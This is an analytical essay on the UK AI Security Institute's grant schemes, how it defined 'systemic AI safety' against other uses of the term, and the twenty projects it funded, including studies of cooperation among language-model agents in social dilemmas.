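# The UK AI Security Institute's Grant Schemes and the Research Areas They Defined

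## The grant schemes and the question of whether they made new fields

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, work on ways to reduce the risks and advise ministers and other governments. It has over 100 technical staff, according to its website. Since 2024 it has also paid people outside government to do research, through three open calls for proposals: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project.

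AISI's calls for proposals grouped the work it wanted to fund under headings such as "systemic AI safety", "control" and "societal resilience". Such headings sometimes become fields with their own journals, jobs and students, but sometimes they do little more than rename existing work while the funding lasts. Few people have argued in print about which of these happened with AISI's calls, but the call documents, the lists of awards and the later behaviour of other funders provide a good deal of evidence.

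### How a testing body came to give grants

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, while Sunak was hosting the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It took over the research team and the chair, Ian Hogarth, of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that April and given £100 million. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's launch announcement, described a testing body whose first task was to have procedures ready for examining powerful new models before companies released them.

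The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute a wider job with three functions: to evaluate AI systems, to drive basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Ministers conceded that evaluations would not be enough, because tests may have built-in limits and governing AI takes more than measuring its risks. The institute would also "conduct and support" promising research that other organisations were neglecting. The paper set out no grant scheme, but the word "support" left room for one, as did the budget. Ministers promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

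The first scheme followed in May 2024. In its opening notice, the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the institute acknowledged that it had so far concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause accidental harm. This is model safety, which involves making the models safer, for instance by testing them for harmful capabilities and building in protections. The new grants were for systemic AI safety, by which the institute meant protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI in use. A team recruited to test models has no particular knowledge of hospitals, courts or telecom networks. Grants let the institute draw on outside experts in these areas, who would have been slow and expensive to hire.

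The AI Safety Institute's FAQ for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), gives much the same reason. AISI wanted to gather ideas from academics, civil society and entrepreneurs, including groups of which it had "little awareness". It also wanted to build a community of researchers and "establish a field of research". Because establishing a field was a stated objective, it is fair to judge the scheme by whether it did so.

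### From "Safety" to "Security"

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, as well as closer links with the defence and intelligence community. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

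Kyle also promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". This appears to conflict with the exclusion of bias. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of early evaluations, and the launch announcement had named bias as one of the harms the institute would explore. Hogarth said the institute had concentrated on security from the start. If so, ministers were bringing the stated remit into line with what the staff already did. One of the critics, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, objected that the government had explicitly cut out bias and might leave unaddressed a range of harms it had earlier promised to tackle.

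Ten days after the speech, Kyle explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that work on bias would continue elsewhere in the department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the AI assurance programme. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle added that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this. The press release had barely mentioned danger from the models themselves, but the Alignment Project would later fund research on it.

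The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in the middle of its first grant round. Shortlisted applicants to the systemic scheme had submitted their detailed budgets by 9 January 2025, before the name changed, and the institute announced the winners afterwards.

### Three schemes in two years

Readers need two terms to understand the later calls. Alignment means designing AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions. AI control means preventing a system's harmful actions even if it attempts them, for example by having a second, trusted model check the system's actions and block suspicious ones. These definitions follow the two research goals in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the list of topics for the Alignment Project.

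In the table below, the budget figures for the systemic grants come from Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, and the number of awards comes from the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners, *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Alignment Project's figures come from the AI Security Institute, which gives them on the project's website.

| Scheme | Dates | Total money | Maximum grant | Awards |
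|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | First notice May 2024, full call October 2024 | £4 million for the first phase, out of £8.5 million earmarked | £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March to 1 August 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | No published figure found |
| Alignment Project | First round 2025 | Over £27 million awarded | £1 million | Over 60 |

The Alignment Project is by far the largest scheme, partly because other governments, companies and philanthropies contributed to it. Its average grant is roughly £450,000, more than twice the £200,000 maximum for a systemic or Challenge Fund project. The larger sum can fund a small research group for a couple of years, while £200,000 pays for something closer to a pilot study. This difference affects whether researchers drawn to an area can stay in it.

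### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund is the least known of the three schemes and the least publicly documented. The government opened it on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the institute changed its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented it as the first fund created under the new institute. The fund was worth £5 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum or 100 at the minimum.

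The fund had four priorities, which Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are the protections that stop people from misusing a model, and that attackers try to get around. For the control priority, the government asked for ways for people to reliably monitor autonomous systems and step in. Societal resilience was AISI's new name for its work on AI's effects on society, which had been the only subject of the 2024 call and was now one of four. Applicants could also propose other topics related to safe and secure AI development.

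The Challenge Fund took applications from anywhere in the world, but only from academic institutions and non-profit organisations, whereas the 2024 call for systemic grants had required a project leader based in the UK but had been open to businesses. For the systemic grants, outside reviewers and an expert panel had sifted the proposals before AISI chose. According to AISI's *Grants* page, Challenge Fund applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and those who got through worked with a member of AISI's staff, called a research sponsor, to revise and complete the full application. AISI allowed two to four weeks for the first stage, about two for the second and up to four for the decision, which fits the 12 weeks from submission reported in UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*.

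A scheme built like this is good at buying research that the institute already wants. Its first stated aim was to stimulate work in line with AISI's "strategic focus areas", and none of its aims resembles the 2024 ambition to establish a field. After three months, *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported over a hundred applications and set out revised priority areas that were closer to AISI's own research agenda. AISI also agreed to pay grant holders monthly in arrears instead of at the end of the project, which could decide whether a small charity was able to apply.

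The notice in Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025, as does a second notice there from 3 July.

AISI does not appear to have published a list of the winners. Its grants page mentions no awards from the fund, but the text dates from mid-2025, when applications were still coming in. The Contracts Finder notices, last edited in October 2025, use standard wording for closed opportunities, which applies whether the buyer is still considering applicants or received no suitable offers. Neither source shows how many awards AISI made. The fund shows how AISI's headings developed between 2024 and 2025, but we can't tell what researchers did with them without the winners' names and project titles.

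### What would count as a new field

Here, a grant call establishes a category if it lastingly changes how people organise research. Researchers begin to describe their own work by the call's heading, other institutions recruit or fund under it, and some of the work would not have existed, or would have gone on in unconnected places, without it. A call repackages an agenda if it puts a new title on questions that researchers were already pursuing, usually under other names, and the work continues much as it would have without the call.

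Relabelling is the applicant's counterpart to a funder's repackaging. It means describing work already planned or under way in the funder's new vocabulary in order to qualify for money. This is common in academia and need not be dishonest. A researcher who has studied automation and operator error for ten years may sincerely consider that work systemic AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, a list of questions AISI answered for applicants to its largest scheme, includes one about whether people turned down by the Systemic Safety programme or the Challenge Fund could reuse the same application. This is a small sign that applicants saw AISI's headings as partly interchangeable.

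In *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) treated new fields as the product of something like a social movement, in which people collectively pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They argued that such a movement is more likely to start when high-status researchers are dissatisfied with their subject's direction. Its success depends on access to jobs, prestige and organisation, on places to recruit, such as departments and conferences, and on presenting its ideas in terms that people in the field already care about. In their account, movements are temporary and either fall apart or succeed and settle into something more stable, such as a discipline.

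According to this theory, a grant call supplies only some of what a field needs. It provides money and can provide places to meet, since AISI required holders of systemic grants to attend regular meetings and present work in progress. It can't provide senior researchers who are unhappy with their own discipline and willing to risk their reputations to change it. The theory also fits state funding a little awkwardly, because a funded research heading meets less open resistance than a challenge to a discipline's accepted ideas, as researchers who think the heading is empty can still apply for the money.

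Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voß deal with that situation more directly in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of Emerging Science and Technology* (2013). They use "umbrella term" to mean a broad label, such as "nanotechnology" or "sustainability research", that connects what scientists do with what policymakers want. Scientists use the term's promise to raise money for varied projects, while policymakers use it to push those projects towards social goals. The term's vagueness can make it seem empty, but it also lets many groups use it. At first the term is fragile, little more than a proposal that certain things belong together. It hardens if programmes, institutes and careers come to depend on it.

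### Five tests

These two accounts and the ordinary practice of evaluating research grants yield five tests that can be applied to each of AISI's calls.

The most direct sign of a new field is new content. A reader can look for it by comparing the questions in a call with earlier research agendas and seeing which ones are missing from those agendas. The comparison has to be between questions rather than titles, because a call can give a familiar question a new title or put a new question under an old one. A combination of old questions can also count as new content if it leads people to study something that those working on the separate questions had not been studying.

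New researchers are people who had not worked on the subject until the call drew them in. AISI sought them in both of its larger schemes. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI welcomed applicants who were only beginning to explore the area alongside those who knew it well. The evidence is what the award holders had published before, and interpreting it takes some judgement. A law professor who wins a grant on AI in the courts is new to AI safety, but may be doing the same work they would have done that year without the grant.

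A label passes the test of use by others if people whom AISI does not pay have adopted it and mean roughly the same thing by it. Evidence can come from other funders' calls, job titles, workshops and university courses, but not from grant reports, because their writers have to use the funder's words. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had a similar test in mind in 2024, when it told applicants that its two main criteria for success were a shared understanding of systemic AI safety "across the cohort and beyond" and finding promising directions for larger grants in a second phase.

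Frickel and Gross's theory most plainly suggests testing whether a field survives after its funding ends. This test takes time, because researchers keep publishing from a grant for a year or two after it runs out, and an early count of papers will make almost any scheme look more successful than it was.

The remaining question is additionality, meaning how much research happened only because of a grant. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made additionality a condition of the Challenge Fund, but applicants have every reason to claim it and reviewers have few means of checking. Rejected applicants would provide better evidence. If most of them found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, the grants probably added little. The systemic scheme may have made a clean comparison possible, since AISI warned applicants that it might partly randomise the shortlist. If it did, chance alone separated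 some shortlisted projects from some that were not, and following up both groups would come close to an experiment. Additionality can also be partial, because a group that relabels a planned project may still use the grant to do it sooner or with more data.

### Why the answers can differ

Nanotechnology shows that a funding programme can do badly on additionality in part and still help form a field. In 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research spending across federal agencies. Many chemists, physicists and materials scientists had worked for years on fine particles, thin films and catalysts, and a good number of them began to call this work nanotechnology once there was money for it. The programme did badly on additionality where it funded this relabelled work, but the name lasted. The journal *Nature Nanotechnology* started in 2006,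 universities opened institutes and degree courses under the name, and people from separate disciplines met in shared laboratories built with the money. Some researchers who had at first changed only their vocabulary gained new colleagues and eventually took up new research problems. An observer in 2002 would have had good grounds to call the label a repackaging, but would have missed the field that later formed around it.

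The tests measure different things, so their results can differ, and doing well on one can make it harder to do well on another. A broad heading spreads easily because many people can use it without changing what they do, but that also invites relabelling. A call could therefore do well on use of the label by others and badly on additionality, both because of its breadth. When a heading is narrow and its questions are precise and new, hardly anyone was already working on them, so little relabelling is possible and few people will take up the name. A grant can also pay for work that would never have happened otherwise but do nothing to establish the new category, because its holder goes on calling the subject epidemiology or contract law.

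A research area's survival after its grants end is strong evidence that they created a field if the area had no following beforehand, because something must have kept researchers there once the money stopped. It is weak evidence for an area that was already active, such as AI control. Researchers were publishing on AI control before the Alignment Project opened, so if they are still doing so in 2030, AISI's grants may have had little to do with it.

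## What the 2024 call meant by systemic AI safety

AISI explained systemic AI safety in several documents between May and October 2024. The wording varied slightly, but the basic idea was always that AI can do harm through the hospitals, markets and media where people use it, so some safety work should focus on those places rather than on the models. Whether systemic AI safety is a distinct subject depends on what it includes and excludes, and AISI was much clearer about some parts of that boundary than others.

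### From Seoul to the October call

Michelle Donelan announced the scheme on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, Donelan said AISI now had ways to evaluate models, and she presented the scheme as the second phase of a plan, making AI safe across society. Ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research in what they called an "emerging field". Their one example of a suitable project was trying to stop fake images from spreading by intervening on the platforms that carry them rather than on the models that generate them. In its "fast grants" notice of the same day, the government invited researchers from any field to apply and said it wanted the work to start before companies built and released more advanced models.

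Christopher Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors, and Shahar Avin led the programme inside the institute. Avin, who had earlier worked at Google, joined on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the centre's announcement at the time.

By the time AISI opened the full call on 15 October, Labour was in office and the case for the grants had shifted a little. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Peter Kyle tied the grants to economic growth. He wanted faster adoption of AI, thought this required public trust, and hoped the research would help earn it. Applicants for the £4 million first phase had six weeks to submit.

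The delivery partners also changed. In May they were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research funding, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In October they were two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. The October announcement does not mention the Turing. So an engineering council and a business funder ran the peer review for a call that covered courts, schools and newsrooms. UKRI has separate councils for the social sciences and the humanities, but neither was a named partner. AISI kept the final decision, which probably limited how much the choice of partners affected who won.

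### The definition

The most careful definition is in the FAQ for applicants, where the AI Safety Institute described systemic AI safety as an effort to protect societies, and their most important infrastructure, from the risks that arise when people put AI to use, both now and later. It contrasted systemic safety with model safety.

The AI Security Institute's October call described a field that aims to understand and reduce "the broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, which sought reviewers for the applications, gave a third description of the work, as safeguarding the systems and infrastructure that are adopting AI, partly "to enable its benefits".

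These definitions don't cover quite the same projects, though most applicants probably treated them as equivalent. The FAQ defines systemic safety as a protective activity, while the call defines it as a field that includes understanding a risk, even if that work hasn't yet made anyone safer. A sociologist's description of how AI is changing a profession therefore fits the call's definition better than the FAQ's. The reviewers' definition mentions benefits, so it leaves room for work on people who use AI too little, which AISI also listed among its possible topics.

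AISI illustrated the contrast with cyber-attacks. In a capability test, researchers measure how much a model could help an attacker. They might ask it to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it, then count how often it succeeds. The success rate doesn't show whether an attack would work on a particular water company, which also depends on how old the company's software is, how quickly its staff install fixes and whether they can run the pumps by hand. In systemic work, researchers study how exposed the company is and how to reduce that exposure, which may include using advanced AI for defence. A company can become more exposed by connecting more equipment to the internet, even if no model improves, while one that has taken its pumps offline may be no worse off when models get much better at hacking.

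A second pair of examples, from AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, is more useful to an applicant because it includes something AISI refused to fund. Both examples are responses to misinformation generated by AI. The first, which AISI put out of scope, is to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on selected material, so that its output is more often true. The second, which AISI put in scope, is to find ways for people to trust genuine content online even while much AI output remains unreliable.

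Within each pair, the harm is the same and only the place where the researcher intervenes differs. AISI therefore used "systemic" mainly to describe where the remedy is applied. The harm could be of any size and didn't have to spread from one organisation to another.

There is a good case for funding this kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that risks can come from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies even when its technical safeguards work as intended. It also described current efforts to make society more resilient as uneven and mostly untested.

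### Aims, scope and measures of success

AISI hoped to gather ideas about the problems AI would cause for societal systems, how to measure them and which remedies to try first. Its other aim in the FAQ was to "establish a field of research". *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's entry in the government's directory of grants, worded this aim more strongly, as to "found a new field". But the May press release and the October call both described the area as "emerging". That is hard to reconcile with founding a field, since some people are already working in an emerging one.

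In 2025, after the first awards, the AI Security Institute's grants page summarised the scheme's objectives as understanding systemic risks, developing safety frameworks and encouraging collaboration across disciplines. The summary no longer included founding a field. This omission makes that ambition look less central than it had in 2024, though it may only reflect a shorter text.

AISI called the scope "deliberately broad". Researchers could study how societal systems are vulnerable to advanced AI, gather new data, or propose and test remedies. The main limit was the time frame, as AISI wanted work focused on the next two to five years and was less interested in very advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. It suggested assuming that, during that period, more sectors would adopt AI, models would act on users' behalf and adapt to their tastes and beliefs, generated audio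 and video would improve, and models would interact with one another more often.

The call suggested five topics that cut across sectors. Researchers could build tools to monitor how AI is spreading through society, or design markets and insurance that put a price on its risks. They could work on infrastructure for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), such as identifiers and activity logs for tracing what an agent did. The other two topics were governance tools and people's over- or under-reliance on AI. The call also listed ten sectors, including education, law, emergency services, transport, and food, water and energy. AISI said the list was not exhaustive.

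The first phase funded exploratory work. Projects had 12 months from 5 February 2025, with extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and their leaders had to report every quarter. AISI said it would use the results to decide what to fund in a second phase of larger grants, but it gave no dates for that phase.

AISI had two success criteria for the first phase, which were to find promising directions for larger grants and to reach a shared understanding of "systemic AI safety". Neither required any hospital or power company to be safer at the end of the year, which seems reasonable for projects this short. The second criterion is unusual because a funder normally knows what its topic means before it asks for proposals, whereas AISI was partly relying on the winners to work that out.

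AISI did not explain how it would tell whether grant holders had come to agree on what counts as systemic AI safety. One simple method would be to ask them at the start and end of the year which projects on an imaginary list qualify, and see whether their answers had converged. Their answers might well not have converged. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), in its review of earlier work, describes what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call a convergence problem. Lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists can each produce a legitimate model of systemic risk that is incompatible with the others, and regulators have no principled way to reconcile them. AISI invited a similar mix of disciplines and relied mainly on a series of meetings to bring them together.

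### Four terms that are easy to confuse with it

The phrase "systemic safety" predates AISI's use of it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness means building models that withstand attackers and rare events. Monitoring means detecting misuse and finding out what models can unexpectedly do. Alignment, as the paper defines it, means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even where those values are hard to specify. The fourth area covers the setting in which people handle AI systems. The December 2021 version of the paper called this area "external safety", and a later revision renamed it "systemic safety" but left the section's content much the same.

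Hendrycks and colleagues worried that insecure or turbulent surroundings would cause AI systems to fail or lead people to misdirect them, whereas AISI worried mostly about what AI would do to its surroundings. In their view, attackers might take over an autonomous system through a flaw in the ordinary software around it, or political leaders might use powerful AI badly in a crisis, just as misunderstandings during the Cold War made even reliable nuclear weapons more dangerous. They proposed using machine learning itself, for example to detect intruders, repair insecure code and forecast events for decision-makers, and treated policy research as necessary but separate. AISI wanted economists, lawyers and teachers to contribute as well. The two meanings of systemic safety overlap on cyber-defence, and AISI may have taken the phrase from the machine learning literature, but the October call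 does not cite the paper.

The meaning of "systemic risk" in EU law is further from the call's. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines it as a risk specific to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of computing, to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision.

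The EU definition covers harms similar to those in AISI's, including damage to public health, security and society as a whole, but it traces them to a different source. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", while AISI looked for risks "beyond the capabilities" of any one model. The EU also places the practical duties on the developer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. AISI's own staff would examine most of these by testing models. A company that retrained its model to reduce a "systemic risk" under EU law would be doing what AISI called model safety, so it could not have won a grant for that work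 under the 2024 call.

Financial regulators use "systemic" in its oldest and clearest sense. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority defines *systemic risk* in its Handbook as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage that system and the wider economy. Hacker and colleagues quote a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, who contrast the breakdown of an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". One bank's failure is systemic if it brings down others, for instance because depositors panic and withdraw money from similar banks, or because the failing bank sells its assets so fast that their price falls. Hacker and colleagues criticise the AI Act for abandoning this tradition and locating the risk in single models rather than in interactions.

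AISI stayed closer to the financial meaning of "systemic" than EU legislators did, but its category also covered much more. It asked about AI agents that affect one another, simultaneous failures across transport networks, and lessons from stress tests in finance. It also invited projects on how teaching should adapt to AI and how workers could retrain, neither of which has to involve a problem spreading from one institution to another.

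Systemic AI safety is closest to sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and organisations that use it. AISI said that systemic AI safety draws on this work, which it called a broader endeavour, and on safety science, the branch of engineering concerned with making whole systems safer. AISI mostly narrowed the scope. A sociotechnical researcher who watches nurses use a chatbot may conclude that its developer should change the way it answers, but under the 2024 call the same researcher had to look for a change in the ward. AISI also preferred concrete and actionable proposals, while many sociotechnical studies end with a description or a criticism.

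### Three hard cases

AISI's one worked example of a problem statement concerns medical and legal chatbots. It pointed out that existing tests such as MedQA measure what a model can do, and that public bodies lacked figures on how many people use AI for medical advice, a standard measure of how far people should rely on it, and scenarios for what heavy use would do to medicine. Research on any of these gaps was in scope, but training a chatbot to make fewer mistakes was not.

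The definition does not settle whether engineering work between these two cases counts as systemic AI safety. The hospital could put a filter between the chatbot and the patient that blocks any dose above a safe limit. It could connect the chatbot to an approved list of medicines, or rewrite the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. None of these changes alters the trained model, but all of them might make its answers more accurate, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning that AISI ruled out. AISI asked for failsafe mechanisms suited to particular settings, so the filter would probably have qualified, even if fine-tuning could reduce the same errors by the same amount. It is less clear whether rewriting the standing instructions would have qualified.

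The chatbot example also shows how broadly the call used the word "systemic". Financial regulators would not call bad advice from one hospital's chatbot systemic. Hacker and colleagues would use the word if many hospitals relied on the same model and it failed in all of them at once. AISI hoped to learn about harms on that scale, but applicants did not have to show that such harms were likely.

Trading agents fit the definition best. Suppose many firms use AI agents to trade shares, and the agents have learned from similar data. When prices dip, each agent sells to limit its losses, which pushes prices down further and makes the agents sell again. Each one may be doing what its owner wanted, and a test of any single agent would find nothing wrong. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a separate level of systemic risk, where several models fail together because they are alike. In its example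 projects, AISI warned of "large-scale coordinated failures" in finance and suggested simulating them and monitoring markets in real time. AISI's interest continued after the 2024 call. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites financial instability caused by autonomous agents as a subject of AISI's societal resilience programme.

Even here, other researchers have drawn the line differently. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and erased about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They treat it as a robustness problem, an example of computer systems coping badly with rare events, to be addressed by making the model sturdier. Under the AI Act, the crash would probably not count as a systemic risk, because simple trading programs can cause one and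 so the danger is not specific to the most advanced models. AISI itself was not entirely consistent, since one of its suggestions for finance was better methods to "assure AI tools", and checking whether a tool is reliable is close to the model testing that the grants were supposed to complement.

In the third case, an electricity company uses AI to detect and block attacks on a power grid. AISI clearly wanted projects like this and suggested automated systems for detecting and responding to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted them too. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included AI built for defence among its goals for making society more resilient. The scheme excluded work on models, yet the team may spend the whole grant training one. The project still fits because the research is meant to make the grid safer, and the model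 is a tool for doing that.

That reading is hard to apply because AISI's definition covers risks that arise with AI deployment, and people attacked power grids long before they had AI to help them. Read strictly, the definition would include a defence against attackers who use AI but exclude the same defence against attackers who don't, even though one piece of software usually stops both. A cybersecurity group with a project already planned could have qualified by adding a truthful paragraph about AI-assisted hackers.

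The defensive tool can also become a new source of the risk it is meant to reduce. If the grid's operators come to depend on it, they are vulnerable when it fails or when someone deceives it. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that operators limit an AI system's authority in high-risk settings, keep its actions visible and reversible, and preserve people's ability to take over. AISI had listed over-reliance on AI in infrastructure as a separate topic, so it could have funded both a project to put AI into the grid and research into whether AI should be used there at all.

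### Whether the definition excludes anything

The definition excluded fine-tuning for accuracy, tests of dangerous capabilities and technical safeguards inside models, which together made up most of what AISI's own staff were doing in 2024. It also excluded research on kinds of AI that might be decades away. A group that worked only on training methods clearly did not qualify.

The boundary on the other side is very hard to find. An economist studying automation and wages, a lawyer studying evidence in court and an engineer studying traffic control could all apply if their work involved advanced AI in some way. Their projects were all connected with AI and society, and none tried to fix the model. That is enough to separate the grants from the work of AISI's testing teams, but it gives the three researchers little reason to read one another's papers.

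AISI could have set a positive condition. Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for systemic risk: the scale of the damage, harm to a group that exceeds the sum of the harms to its members, the chance that the harm is irreversible, and connections through which a failure can spread unpredictably. Under these criteria, the trading agents would have qualified easily, but the chatbot would have qualified only if many hospitals shared the same model. Most applicants studying classroom teaching would have had to make a much stronger case. Reviewers may have applied similar criteria informally, since the May notice gave priority to "significant systemic risks", but applicants did not have to meet a stated threshold.

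AISI left the definition loose at least partly by choice. It wanted ideas from groups it barely knew, and a strict definition would have discouraged some of them from applying. That seems defensible to me for a first round of small grants, but it meant that much of what "systemic AI safety" meant in practice came from the selection panel and the twenty projects AISI chose.

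## The twenty systemic safety projects

AISI received over 300 applications for the systemic safety grants and funded 20. The 2024 call put few limits on the subject, so the funded projects are a better guide than the definition to what AISI was willing to treat as systemic AI safety.

### How AISI chose them

More than 150 outside reviewers, working for EPSRC and Innovate UK, cut the applications to a shortlist of 82. An expert panel then judged the 82 on merit and potential impact, and AISI made the final selection. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel, according to AISI's announcement.

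AISI received more than 300 applications, so the success rate was at most 6.7%. About a quarter of applicants got past the outside reviewers, and about a quarter of those won a grant. The low rate is weak evidence about the quality of the rejected proposals, because AISI had largely settled the number of awards in advance. In its May 2024 notice, the UK government said it expected to make around 20 exploratory grants, and 20 grants at the £200,000 maximum would use exactly the £4 million set aside for the first phase.

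The 62 shortlisted applicants who were not funded would be the natural comparison group for measuring what the grants added. AISI did not name them in the announcement or say whether it had used the partial lottery it had told applicants it might use.

AISI's blog index dates the announcement to 3 April 2025, about two months late. The UK government had planned to confirm the winners at the end of January and make the awards in February. Projects were due to start on 5 February, so some teams may have been working for eight weeks before AISI named them. In April AISI spoke of results over "the next 12 months", which suggests that others started later. Either way, the standard grant period was over by spring 2026.

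AISI had hoped for applications from businesses and civil society as well as academics, but 17 of the 20 projects involve at least one university. The other three are run by the Alan Turing Institute, a company called Newton's Tree, and the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator) with a partner firm. The Turing had been a delivery partner for the scheme in May 2024, but the October announcement did not list it as one. No trade union or campaign group leads a project.

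### What the projects study

AISI described the portfolio under seven headings but did not say which projects belonged under each. The table assigns each project to one heading based on its title and AISI's short descriptions.

| Subject | Projects | What they cover, with the project leads |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sectors | 7 | Language models in clinics (Shuaib); AI agents in judicial decisions (Keers, Liu, McCarroll); investment strategies (Serb, Prodromakis); synthetic data for self-driving vehicles (Lu, Palade, Davis); high-hazard industry (Thomson, Waine); learning from AI incidents (Macrae); resilience and accountability (Liza, Ahmed, Deane) |
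| AI agents interacting | 3 | Cooperation among generative agents (Du); competitive and cooperative games (Miceli-Barone, Belle, Cohen); agents in telecom networks (Zaidi, Nizami, Hafeez) |
| Work | 3 | Workplace skills against systemic risks (Neff); training people who work with maritime and other robots (Bentley, Meadow, Wavell); AI in the public sector (Sheil, Schooling, Ganesh) |
| Misinformation | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents (Babuta, Janjeva, Stockwell); agents that check information (Bronstein, Rabbany, Huang) |
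| Privacy | 2 | AI in wearable devices (McGill, Jones, Guha); models that work out where a photo was taken (Ehsan, Stilgoe, Milford) |
| Secure infrastructure | 2 | Agents that operate a computer (Bibi, Torr, Mahdi); confidential computing (Kogias, Haddadi) |
| Decision theory | 1 | Hard choices (Hawes, Chang) |

Two of these placements are debatable. AISI mentioned telecom networks under infrastructure, but the table counts the Leeds team's project under cooperation among agents because that is the subject of its title. The title of the project by Liza and colleagues does not identify a sector. It may be the education project, since AISI's description mentions education and none of the 20 titles does.

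The seven projects in the largest group share little except that mistakes in their sectors have serious consequences. AISI had explained systemic safety by contrasting a model's hacking ability with a particular organisation's exposure to hackers, so it is surprising that none of the titles is about protecting a power or water company from attack. None mentions insurance either, although the call had suggested it as a topic.

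### Cooperation among AI agents

Yali Du of King's College London won a grant to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate. AI assistants that each serve their own user well can together produce a result that none of the users wanted. For example, if many assistants use the same online service heavily, it slows down for everyone.

Du's group published closely related papers before and after the award. In January 2025, Willis, Du and colleagues had two language models write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*). In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The models were told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral and wrote each strategy in plain English, which one of the models then turned into a computer program. This lets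 people read and test a strategy before anyone uses it.

Willis and colleagues put the programs into simulated populations of 12 players, where copies of the more successful players gradually replaced the others. With the simplest prompt and equal numbers of each type at the start, populations using GPT-4o's strategies became entirely aggressive in 14% of runs. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, this happened in 66% of runs. That is almost exactly the share expected if aggression gave no advantage or disadvantage, so most of the risk in this case came from the starting mix.

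The later paper, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used the same two steps with far more players. It collected 9,216 strategies from three newer models, half written to favour the group and half to favour the individual. One of its three tests was the public goods game, in which each player either keeps one unit of money or puts it into a pot. The pot doubles and is split equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. In a group of *n* players, someone who contributes a unit gets back 2/*n* of it, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by keeping the unit, and that gain is larger in bigger groups.

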